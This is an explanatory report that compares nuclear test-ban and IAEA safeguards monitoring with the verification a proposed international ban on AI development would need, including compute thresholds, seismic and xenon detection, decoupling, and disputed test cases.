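# Nuclear test-ban and safeguards monitoring as precedents for enforcing a ban on AI development

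## What the nuclear monitors watch for and what an AI ban would forbid

Two international organizations in Vienna look for nuclear activity that treaties forbid. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants to check that nobody has taken material for a bomb. Some researchers want governments to stop the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems until someone knows how to build them safely. Each party to such an agreement would need a way to find out whether the others were cheating, which is an old problem in arms control. These researchers cite the nuclear monitors as evidence that the problem can be solved.

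### Explosions and missing material

The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Its inspectors check compliance with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the NPT and a handful of regional treaties bind all but ten states to that promise. Five of the ten belong to the NPT as recognized nuclear-weapon states, and the other five have joined no non-proliferation treaty.

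A state that has made this promise may still run reactors and hold the uranium and plutonium that go with them, so finding such material doesn't show that the state has broken its promise. The IAEA has to verify that none of the material goes into weapons, and its measures for doing so, called safeguards, start with the state declaring how much it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the plant's layout with the declared design, and install cameras and seals. These measures work at declared facilities, which are the sites the state has reported. An undeclared facility has no reported records to check, so the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies and on its own more limited information.

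The test-ban treaty forbids an event, the nuclear explosion, which is one very conspicuous step in the long process of developing weapons. Its first article, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no minimum size. A state may still keep thousands of warheads and design new ones without breaking the treaty. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the idea behind the treaty is that a total ban on testing constrains the improvement of weapons and the development of new types.

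An explosion and a diversion call for different kinds of monitoring. An explosion happens at one moment and leaves signatures, physical traces such as seismic waves or radioactive gas that analysts can use to identify it. A sensor on another continent can record them, even if nobody has declared anything beforehand. Diverted plutonium produces no such signal, so an inspector has to find the loss by comparing measurements with the facility's records, which requires that the records exist and that the inspector has access to the material. Both kinds of monitoring have a detection threshold, the smallest event, quantity or facility that the system can reliably detect. The threshold is an explosion of a certain strength for the test-ban network and an amount of missing material for the IAEA. For secret sites, it depends heavily on what intelligence agencies happen to know.

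### A treaty that is not in force and a network that is running

The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed it that day. An earlier treaty had covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and this one added underground explosions. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of them have not, so the treaty is still not in force. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Nearly all other states support the treaty. With Tonga's ratification in July 2026 (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*),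 it has 188 signatories and 179 ratifying states.

The CTBTO does not formally exist yet, so a Preparatory Commission runs the monitoring provisionally. It does this mainly through the International Monitoring System (IMS), a network of seismic, hydroacoustic (underwater sound), infrasound (low-frequency sound in the air) and radionuclide stations. The complete system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the stations as meeting its specifications. The commission is small, with 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, 218 of whom work on verification. Its 2026 budget is $139.3 million, counting a euro as a dollar, as the commission does for budgeting. Its finances are under some strain. According to CTBTO figures, it had collected about 84 percent of 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from roughly 95 percent a year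 earlier.

Russia has kept cooperating with the monitoring network since withdrawing its ratification of the test-ban treaty. It hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities, and the last of those 32 was certified in December 2023, shortly after that decision. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's commission, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that Russia keeps its stations running and sends their data to Vienna.

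However, the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force, so for now the inspectors rehearse. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) describes the latest rehearsal, which brought almost 250 experts and about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia in November 2026 to investigate a fictional explosion. It was the organization's third full field exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

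Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them in North Korea. That restraint has looked less secure since October 2025, when US President Donald Trump said he had told the military to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. His energy secretary later said that no underground nuclear tests were planned, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*. Russia says it will test only if the United States does so first.

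The test ban is a mixed precedent even apart from the quality of its sensors. States built and paid for the monitoring network and shared its data without being legally bound by the treaty. But they have not managed to bring on-site inspections into operation, and the holdouts include the countries with the largest arsenals.

### The terms of a ban on AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards AI far smarter than humans as a danger to human survival, published a draft treaty in November 2025.

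An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Programmers don't write the weights by hand. In a training run, an automated process feeds the model data and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Using a finished model is called inference. Large-scale training and inference both run on AI chips, which are specialized processors that do many calculations in parallel. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

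A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This measures the amount of work regardless of speed, so many chips can do the same work in days or a few chips in years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement that sets two compute thresholds, or limits on the amount of computation used in training. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations). Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and the authorities would monitor the run. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without approval. A separate rule would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen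 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The time a cluster needs to reach the threshold is roughly the threshold divided by the cluster's total speed, which is the number of chips times the speed of each. For an H100, we assume a sustained speed of 5 × 10^14 operations a second in training, about half its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Threshold | What applies above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
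|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | about 2 weeks | about 6 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | about 4 years | about 23 days |

A group that stayed within the 16-chip limit would need years to reach the prohibited zone, so the limit does protect the upper threshold. It protects the lower threshold much less, because the same group could train past 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, without approval and outside any monitored building.

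The upper threshold is also strict compared with the compute used to train existing systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, nobody could repeat either run, though people could keep using existing AI. They explain that the threshold is this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach a dangerous level of capability, and setting it too high could be catastrophic. The parties could change the thresholds later. This uncertainty matters for any comparison with the test ban, which forbids nuclear explosions themselves, while the draft uses 10^24 FLOP as a proxy for the unknown point at which AI becomes dangerous.

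Compute thresholds alone would not stay effective, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence or that would undermine the agreement's verification. This restriction has no numerical threshold, and the research it covers has no obvious signature. The means of checking compliance are interviews, whistleblowers and legal prohibition.

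A coalition led by the United States and China would run the scheme, and the halt might last for decades. Its monitoring would be more like the IAEA's than the test-ban network's, because a forbidden training run resembles a diversion of nuclear material much more than an explosion. The chips and the building are legal, and the same machines may have been serving customers the week before. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a form of accounting in which the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and verify what they are doing. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the hardware from the outset, whereas the test-ban commission has operated for almost thirty years without a right to carry out on-site inspections.

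### The argument from precedent

The argument for using the nuclear monitors as a model for an AI ban has four steps. In this argument, "narrow" means built to recognize one forbidden activity.

1. Narrow instruments and human inspectors detected the nuclear violations that mattered.
2. They could do this because the forbidden activity needs scarce physical things that leave signatures.
3. Dangerous AI development needs such things too.
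4. So a narrow monitor could enforce a ban on AI development.

Few people defend all four in this bare form. Baker's careful review provides most of the support for the historical claim. In that review, the strongest verification system of each type (non-proliferation, US–Russian arms limitation, test bans) has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations, especially secret nuclear facilities. However, this record would not include violations that nobody discovered. The successes also did not all come from narrow instruments, since the IAEA relies heavily on intelligence agencies for leads.

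Baker claims less about AI than the fourth step does. The report deals only with training on large numbers of specialized chips, and concludes that verification could become about as hard as problems that nuclear arms control has already managed. For that to happen, engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the secrets on them, and governments would have to set up a modest monitoring system early that they could expand quickly once there was political will. Baker also expected states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security ranked low among their priorities in 2023. The report's sample rules are milder than a ban. For example, one would stop a training run once the model's offensive hacking ability reached a set level.

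MIRI relies mainly on the claim about scarce physical things. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say that advances in AI or in development methods could make it less so. They would use a broad set of tools to find hidden chips: supply-chain records, power-consumption data, espionage, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site that another party demands). If MIRI is right about what a ban requires, it would need more monitoring than the fourth step claims.

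Detecting a violation also does not ensure that the ban will be enforced. This problem comes up often in the debate over an "IAEA for AI", an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to popularize. In one version, an international agency would track advanced chips and their uses as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It inspects, weighs the evidence and can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the outcome depends on the major powers. Wasil also doubts that the conditions that led to the IAEA's founding can be repeated. The atomic bombings of the Second World War had made the danger plain to everyone, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat.

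In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) finds both "transferable lessons" and "false equivalence" in the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI safety. The paper cites skeptics including Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, who argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. It also includes the criticism that talk of nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic harms, such as the failure of AI systems that run national infrastructure. McNamara wants to keep the political parallels: stigma against dangerous practices, expert communities that help write the rules, and step-by-step reciprocity between rivals. These parallels do not establish that anyone can detect a secret training run.

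Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who support international inspection of AI and propose a new body to carry it out, raise the objection that bears most directly on detection. They write that sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector at such a site has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than checking whether a substance is present. They add that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. MIRI's thresholds are one way to avoid judging capabilities, because inspectors can count operations without assessing what the finished model could do. The thresholds stay useful only as long as dangerous models need that many operations.

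## How the test-ban network detects an explosion

Supporters of the argument from precedent claim that narrow instruments detected the nuclear violations that mattered. The test-ban network, the IMS, is probably their best example. It works without declarations or visits, is designed to detect one kind of event, and recorded all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Its ability to detect a test that a state tried to hide is less certain and depends mostly on the size of the explosion.

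### Four kinds of sensor

The treaty specifies the type and location of each of the 321 stations. The sensitivities in the table come from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report by a US expert committee. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.

| Technology | What the sensors measure | Stations | Main environment | Explosion the network can detect |
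|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Motion of the ground | 170 | Underground | About 0.1 to 0.6 kiloton, depending on the region |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in water | 11 | Oceans | 10 tons or less worldwide, under 1 ton in most of the ocean |
| Infrasound | Low-frequency pressure waves in air | 60 | Atmosphere | 1 kiloton over 90 to 95 percent of the Earth, once the network is complete |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at half the stations radioactive gas | 80 | Atmosphere, and gas leaking from below ground or water | Under 1 ton in most places, for an explosion in the air |

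According to Auer and Prior's *A new era of nuclear test verification* (2014), the 50 primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously and make the first detection. Another 120 auxiliary stations have the same instruments but send data only on request, which analysts use to refine the time and place of an event. Many stations are arrays, with sensors spread over an area of a few to several hundred square kilometers. Combining their signals suppresses the random noise at each sensor. Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) puts the theoretical gain in sensitivity at the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 would be four times as sensitive as a single instrument. The real gain is somewhat smaller.

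Only 11 stations cover the oceans, because sound travels so well there. Sound moves most slowly in a layer about a kilometer down, and refraction bends sound waves back toward this layer before they hit the surface or the seabed. Six stations have underwater microphones, most of them in this layer, and a single station can monitor an entire ocean basin. The other five are less sensitive. They use seismometers on the coast to pick up the vibration when underwater sound hits land.

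An infrasound station consists of 4 to 15 very sensitive barometers, each at the center of a rosette of pipes that reduces wind noise. A radionuclide station pumps air through a filter for up to a day and then measures the radiation from what the filter caught. Radionuclide detection is slow because the wind has to carry the material to the station, but it provides the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear.

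Satellites can also detect the flash of an above-ground explosion. The IMS has no satellites, so this detection depends on national technical means, the satellites and sensors that individual states run.

### From arrivals to a location

North Korea's third nuclear test, at 02:57:51 UTC on 12 February 2013, shows how the system works. The explosion sent out P-waves, in which rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. They are the fastest seismic waves, so they arrive first. S-waves, in which the rock moves sideways, travel about 60 percent as fast.

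Software at the International Data Centre in Vienna compares the average strength of each station's signal over a short recent window with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a preset value, the software registers an arrival. This works for any sudden signal, whatever its shape, and a good station may register tens or hundreds a day. The software then groups arrivals that could have come from the same source and searches for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that fit them best.

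Even a single station can roughly estimate the distance to the source from the gap between the P-wave and S-wave arrivals. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometers a second and S-waves at 4.8, each kilometer adds about 0.083 seconds to the gap, so a one-minute gap puts the source about 720 kilometers away. An array also measures the direction the waves came from, which turns the distance into an approximate location. The estimate improves quickly with more stations, because the location has to fit all the arrival times at once.

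In 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded North Korea's nuclear test, the farthest of them in Paraguay. Two infrasound stations, in Japan and Russia, picked up pressure waves from the shaking of the mountains above the explosion. Signatory states received the first estimates of the explosion's size and location in about an hour, before North Korea announced the test. They received estimates reviewed by analysts by 17:00 UTC the next day, according to the CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name). The data center placed the explosion within an area of 181 square kilometers. In 2006, when there were fewer stations and the explosion was weaker, the area was 880 square kilometers. Both are below the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometers for an on-site inspection.

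### Separating explosions from earthquakes

The data center's daily bulletin typically lists more than 100 events, almost none of which are relevant to the treaty. Worldwide, about 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude. Analysts have three main ways to pick out an explosion.

Depth is the simplest way to tell an earthquake from an explosion. Nobody can place a bomb 10 kilometers underground, so an event definitely deeper than that is almost certainly an earthquake. Analysts estimate depth partly from waves that travel up from the source, bounce off the surface and arrive shortly after the direct P-wave.

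Many earthquakes are shallow, however, so analysts also compare different kinds of waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which makes mostly P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes strong S-waves and strong surface waves (slow waves that roll along the ground). Seismologists therefore calculate one magnitude from waves that pass through the Earth's interior (mb) and another from surface waves (Ms). A shallow earthquake has a larger Ms than a shallow explosion with the same mb. According to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021), mb was 1.22 times Ms for North Korea's September 2016 test and 1.24 times Ms for its September 2017 test.

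The surface waves of small events disappear in the background noise, so analysts compare the strength of P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies instead. They can do this only at stations within about 1,600 kilometers of the event. A high ratio of P to S points to an explosion. The National Research Council says such methods have improved the ability to tell explosions from earthquakes by a factor of 10 or more, and estimates that fewer than about one event a year remains a problem.

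An event near China's Lop Nor test site on 27 February 2022 had an mb of 4.8, about the size of North Korea's 2013 test and large enough for these comparisons to work well. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests there.

The CTBTO can supply the measurements and screen out events that look like earthquakes, but the treaty leaves it to each member state to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

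### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one unit means ten times the wave amplitude. To find the yield, the energy that an explosion released, seismologists use formulas fitted to past tests whose yields they know. For the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the usual formula is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, credit it to work by Ringdal and colleagues in 1992. One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and 10 kilotons give 5.20. The slope is 0.75 because testers usually bury larger bombs deeper, which weakens the signal a little. If every explosion took place at the same depth, the slope would be 1.

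The constant in the formula depends on geology. In Nevada, P-waves lose more energy on their way out of the region, so the National Research Council uses 4.05 instead of 4.45. An event of magnitude 4.45 would therefore mean a yield of 1 kiloton at Semipalatinsk and about 3.4 kilotons in Nevada. At Novaya Zemlya, the main Russian site, the constant is 4.30. With a slope of 0.75, an error of just 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 percent.

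India's tests of 11 May 1998 led to a long argument over yield. US researchers applied the Semipalatinsk formula and got 12 kilotons for the largest explosion. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, argued that a formula for granite in Nevada and the Sahara fits the site better, and that the yield was about 60 kilotons. The higher figure would mean that India's thermonuclear bomb had worked as designed. Nobody disputed that India had tested. A ban on all nuclear explosions does not require an exact yield, so its monitors can avoid most disputes like this one.

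The committee uses a slope of 1 for the detection threshold, because a tester would probably not bury a very small explosion at the shallow depth that the 0.75 formula implies. In 2007, with 38 primary stations sending data, the IMS had a 90 percent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.8 event anywhere in the world at three or more stations, which is enough to locate it. An explosion of that magnitude has a yield of 0.22 kiloton where seismic waves travel well and 0.56 kiloton where they travel poorly. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the threshold was magnitude 3.4, or 0.09 to 0.22 kiloton.

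In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) gave a more conservative figure, saying that the IMS can detect explosions of approximately 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two figures are compatible, since 500 tonnes is close to the committee's estimate for the least favorable regions. Other seismic networks can detect smaller explosions. The committee estimates that stations within 1,600 kilometers can detect explosions of about 20 tonnes in the countries that the United States watches most closely.

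### Muffling an explosion

A tester can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts, cracks and pushes the surrounding rock. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, to as much as 100 times atmospheric pressure, and the rock flexes and springs back without permanent damage. Seismologists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is the ratio of the seismic waves' amplitude without the cavity to their amplitude with it.

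The best measurement of decoupling comes from the 1966 US test Sterling, which released 0.38 kiloton in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The National Research Council gives a decoupling factor of about 72. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a reduction by a factor of about 70 would lower the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion by 1.85, from 4.45 to 2.60. The committee gets 2.4 for the same explosion in the salt at Azgir in Kazakhstan, where the cavity is deeper than usual. Both values are far below the magnitude of 3.4 that the IMS reliably detects in Asia.

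Decoupling a larger explosion takes a larger cavity, and much of the benefit disappears if the cavity is too small. Fully decoupling 5 kilotons in salt would take a sphere about 73 meters across, some 900 meters down. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity of that width at Azgir and achieved a decoupling factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, at magnitude 4.06. Kitov cites a test in an Azgir cavity as a success that seismometers outside the Soviet Union missed. If both accounts refer to the same explosion, the recorded magnitude is strong evidence against Kitov's.

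Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. Calculations for a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion show the seismic signal reduced by a factor of 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at 10 cycles a second, a frequency that nearby stations can often record. A cavity also makes radioactive gas more likely to escape. An ordinary underground test heats and crushes the surrounding rock, which helps seal it, whereas a decoupled test leaves existing cracks open.

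The usual thresholds assume a 90 percent chance of detection because a monitor wants to be likely to detect a test, but a state planning a secret test wants a low chance of being caught. A summary of the same study by the National Academies estimates that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America who would accept at most a 10 percent chance of detection by the IMS would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling. Smaller tests could therefore still be possible, though judging whether they would be worth the trouble involves weapons policy as well as seismology.

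Evidence about decoupling is still limited because countries have carried out very few decoupled tests. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the aim was to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

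### Showing that an explosion was nuclear

Monitors cannot tell from seismic waves whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. To find out, they need to detect material that only nuclear fission produces. The most useful is xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing and so can escape through cracks in the rock when other products stay behind.

A nuclear explosion produces four forms (isotopes) of radioactive xenon that are useful for monitoring. The half-life, the time in which half of the material decays, is 9.17 hours for xenon-135, 2.2 days for xenon-133m, 5.25 days for xenon-133 and 11.8 days for xenon-131m. Reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so detecting it is only weak evidence of an explosion. Analysts therefore compare the proportions of the isotopes, because an explosion produces more xenon-135 and xenon-133m relative to xenon-133 than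 a reactor does. They can also estimate when the explosion happened, because the proportions shift as the shorter-lived isotopes decay.

After North Korea's 2013 test, a month passed without any sign of xenon from it. Xenon-131m and xenon-133 then turned up in a sample that a station at Takasaki, Japan, collected on 8 April, 55 days after the test. In 55 days, xenon-133 falls to about 1/1,400 of its starting amount and xenon-131m to about 1/25, so the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 rises more than fiftyfold, even before counting the xenon-131m produced by decaying iodine. Analysts calculated from the ratio in the sample that the fission had taken place about 50 days earlier, which fits the date of the test. A station at Ussuriysk, Russia, found xenon with a similar history.

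To find out where the gas came from, analysts ran a weather model backward from Takasaki, using recorded winds to calculate which regions could have released it at each earlier time. The North Korean test site was in one of those regions. The calculation gives a wide area, so it cannot replace the seismic location. But the combined evidence makes a strong case for a nuclear test, because the xenon came from a nuclear reaction whose possible region and date were compatible with the place and time of the explosion in the seismic data.

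Even a complete gas-sampling network would miss some tests. The National Research Council reproduces a CTBTO calculation that 39 stations would have an 88 percent chance, averaged over the globe, of detecting a 1-kiloton underground explosion within 14 days if a tenth of its xenon escapes promptly. That figure depends heavily on the assumed leak. The council's committee judged that xenon may be detectable off-site after at least half of underground tests near 1 kiloton or larger, even those by experienced testers, which may still leave a large share of tests without confirmation from xenon.

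### The six North Korean tests

North Korea's tests are the main evidence of how the system performs in practice. The table gives body-wave magnitudes from the data center in Vienna.

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | IMS stations | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Found after about two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | Found after seven to eight weeks |
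| 6 January 2016 | About 4.9 | Not given | None reported |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Not given | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | More than 100 | None reported |

The last three xenon entries are based on CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, a short overview of all six tests that mentions xenon only for 2006 and 2013. Auer and Prior count 59 seismic stations for 2009, slightly fewer than the CTBTO's total.

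North Korea's first test was the hardest to detect because it was small, only about 60 percent of the network was running, and the network had no gas-sampling station in East Asia. A station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, still detected xenon-133 at a level consistent with a leak from the Korean peninsula. A mobile unit in South Korea also found xenon.

In 2009 the network was larger and the explosion stronger, yet no station detected xenon. The rock most likely trapped the gas, and most of it would have decayed within several weeks. The stations could also have missed a small leak, since only part of the gas network was running. The lack of xenon cast little doubt on the test, because North Korea had announced it and the seismic signals matched.

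The late detection in 2013 fits the same explanation, except that after weeks underground the gas escaped in a quantity that two stations could still measure. It may have seeped through fractures as the air pressure changed, or somebody may have opened a tunnel. The CTBTO was the only organization to detect radioactivity from that test, and it would probably have found nothing if the gas had escaped a few weeks later.

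The seismic record has no such gaps. Researchers compared the shapes of the waves to place the five tests from 2009 onward within a circle about 2 kilometers wide, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) reports that stations also recorded small aftershocks after the two largest tests, most of them between magnitude 2.4 and 3.4. Good stations can therefore detect nearby events far below the official threshold.

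This record is weak evidence, however, that the system would catch a country trying to hide a test. North Korea wanted the world to know about its bombs. It announced all six tests, made no evident attempt to muffle them, and used a site that other countries were watching after 2006. The smallest test was also close to or above 500 tonnes, the yield that the CTBTO says it can detect.

### The flash of 1979

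The best-known disputed event happened before the treaty, on 22 September 1979, when a US Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because the shock wave heats the air until it is opaque, which hides the fireball for a fraction of a second. The Vela satellites had recorded many double flashes before, all from nuclear tests.

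This time the satellite's two light sensors disagreed about the strength of the second flash, and aircraft that searched for radioactive debris found none. A White House panel led by the MIT engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. Many scientists in US intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories disagreed, and some cited underwater sounds recorded at about the same time. No country has admitted to a test. The main suspect is Israel, possibly with help from South Africa.

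Investigators in 1979 had one clear signal from an aging satellite, and their other evidence was weak. A test like the one some suspect took place then would be much harder to dispute today, because the IMS would provide several independent checks. Another CTBTO calculation, also reproduced by the National Research Council, puts the average chance of detecting radioactive particles from a 1-kiloton atmospheric explosion within 14 days at about 97 percent. Infrasound and underwater sensors would probably record the explosion too.

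### A possible Chinese test in June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometers away. He considered it very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he also accused China of using decoupling to hide it. China called the charge unfounded and said that the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

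The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 9:18 UTC on that day. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organization said it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. The coordinates it gave for the two events are nearly 60 kilometers apart, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, although locations for such weak signals can be far off.

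Ben Dando heads seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests. He told NPR, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), that the ratios of the different waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, and he thought a natural event was still possible.

The magnitude of 2.75 doesn't rule out the accusation, because a small, muffled nuclear test could produce it, but so could a small earthquake or a chemical blast. In a magnitude-yield formula with a constant of 4.45 and a slope of 1, it corresponds to about 20 tons for an explosion in close contact with the rock. Kitov notes that a long, tunnel-like cavity reduces the signal by a factor of about 5 to 10, which would raise the yield to between 100 and 200 tons. If the signal were reduced by a factor of 70, the yield would be about 1.4 kilotons.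 That is hard to believe, because the test site has no thick salt deposits, and a cavity in hard rock is difficult to build and more likely to leak.

Kitov searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 again with a more sensitive method, which uses the recorded waves of a known event as a template to find weaker signals of the same shape. Using 76 templates, Kitov found 30 possible events in the wider region over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests mining and other industrial work. The standard bulletin had listed only one event in the area, at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, with a magnitude of 3.87. Kitov considers it too strong to be the alleged test. The search did not identify a nuclear test, but it showed how much routine processing misses. Kitov estimates that the region's catalog is complete only down to about magnitude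 4.

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images of the test site and found nothing conclusive for or against the accusation. Inspectors might find radioactive gas or other traces, but they can't go until the treaty enters into force.

This case matters more to the argument from precedent than any single North Korean test, because it is the kind of event a cheating state would try to produce. The network detected a signal, but its data were not enough to identify the cause. Yeaw may have had other evidence that he could not publish. Without seeing that evidence, other governments must either trust the United States or suspend judgment.

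### Why explosions are easier to detect than most activities

Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its signal reaches different stations, so the signal needs a sharp beginning. This method would not work for a process that runs for weeks, such as enriching uranium or training an AI model, because there would be no distinct arrival to time.

An explosion also releases a lot of energy, about 4 trillion joules per kiloton, in far less than a second. Only a small part of it becomes seismic waves, but that is enough for stations on other continents to detect. A designer who wants to learn from a full nuclear explosion can't avoid releasing this energy by working more slowly.

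Muffling an explosion in a cavity helps only up to a point, and building the cavity is a large construction project that satellites might detect. The cavity also weakens only the seismic waves. The tester still has to contain the xenon, which the cavity makes harder.

Innocent events that resemble a large underground nuclear explosion are rare. This surprised some experts, who had worried in the early 1990s that mine blasts would swamp the monitors. Industry uses about 5 million tons of chemical explosives a year, and a few hundred blasts a year exceed 1 kiloton. But Khalturin and colleagues report that seismic bulletins contain about a hundred times fewer of these blasts than the amounts of explosive would suggest. Mining companies usually fire many small charges one after another to break the rock efficiently, which produces much weaker waves than a single large charge. This typically lowers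 the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units, so a 1-kiloton mine blast registers at roughly magnitude 2.6 to 3.1. A fully decoupled nuclear explosion of the same yield would register at about 2.6, among the mine blasts and hundreds of small earthquakes a day.

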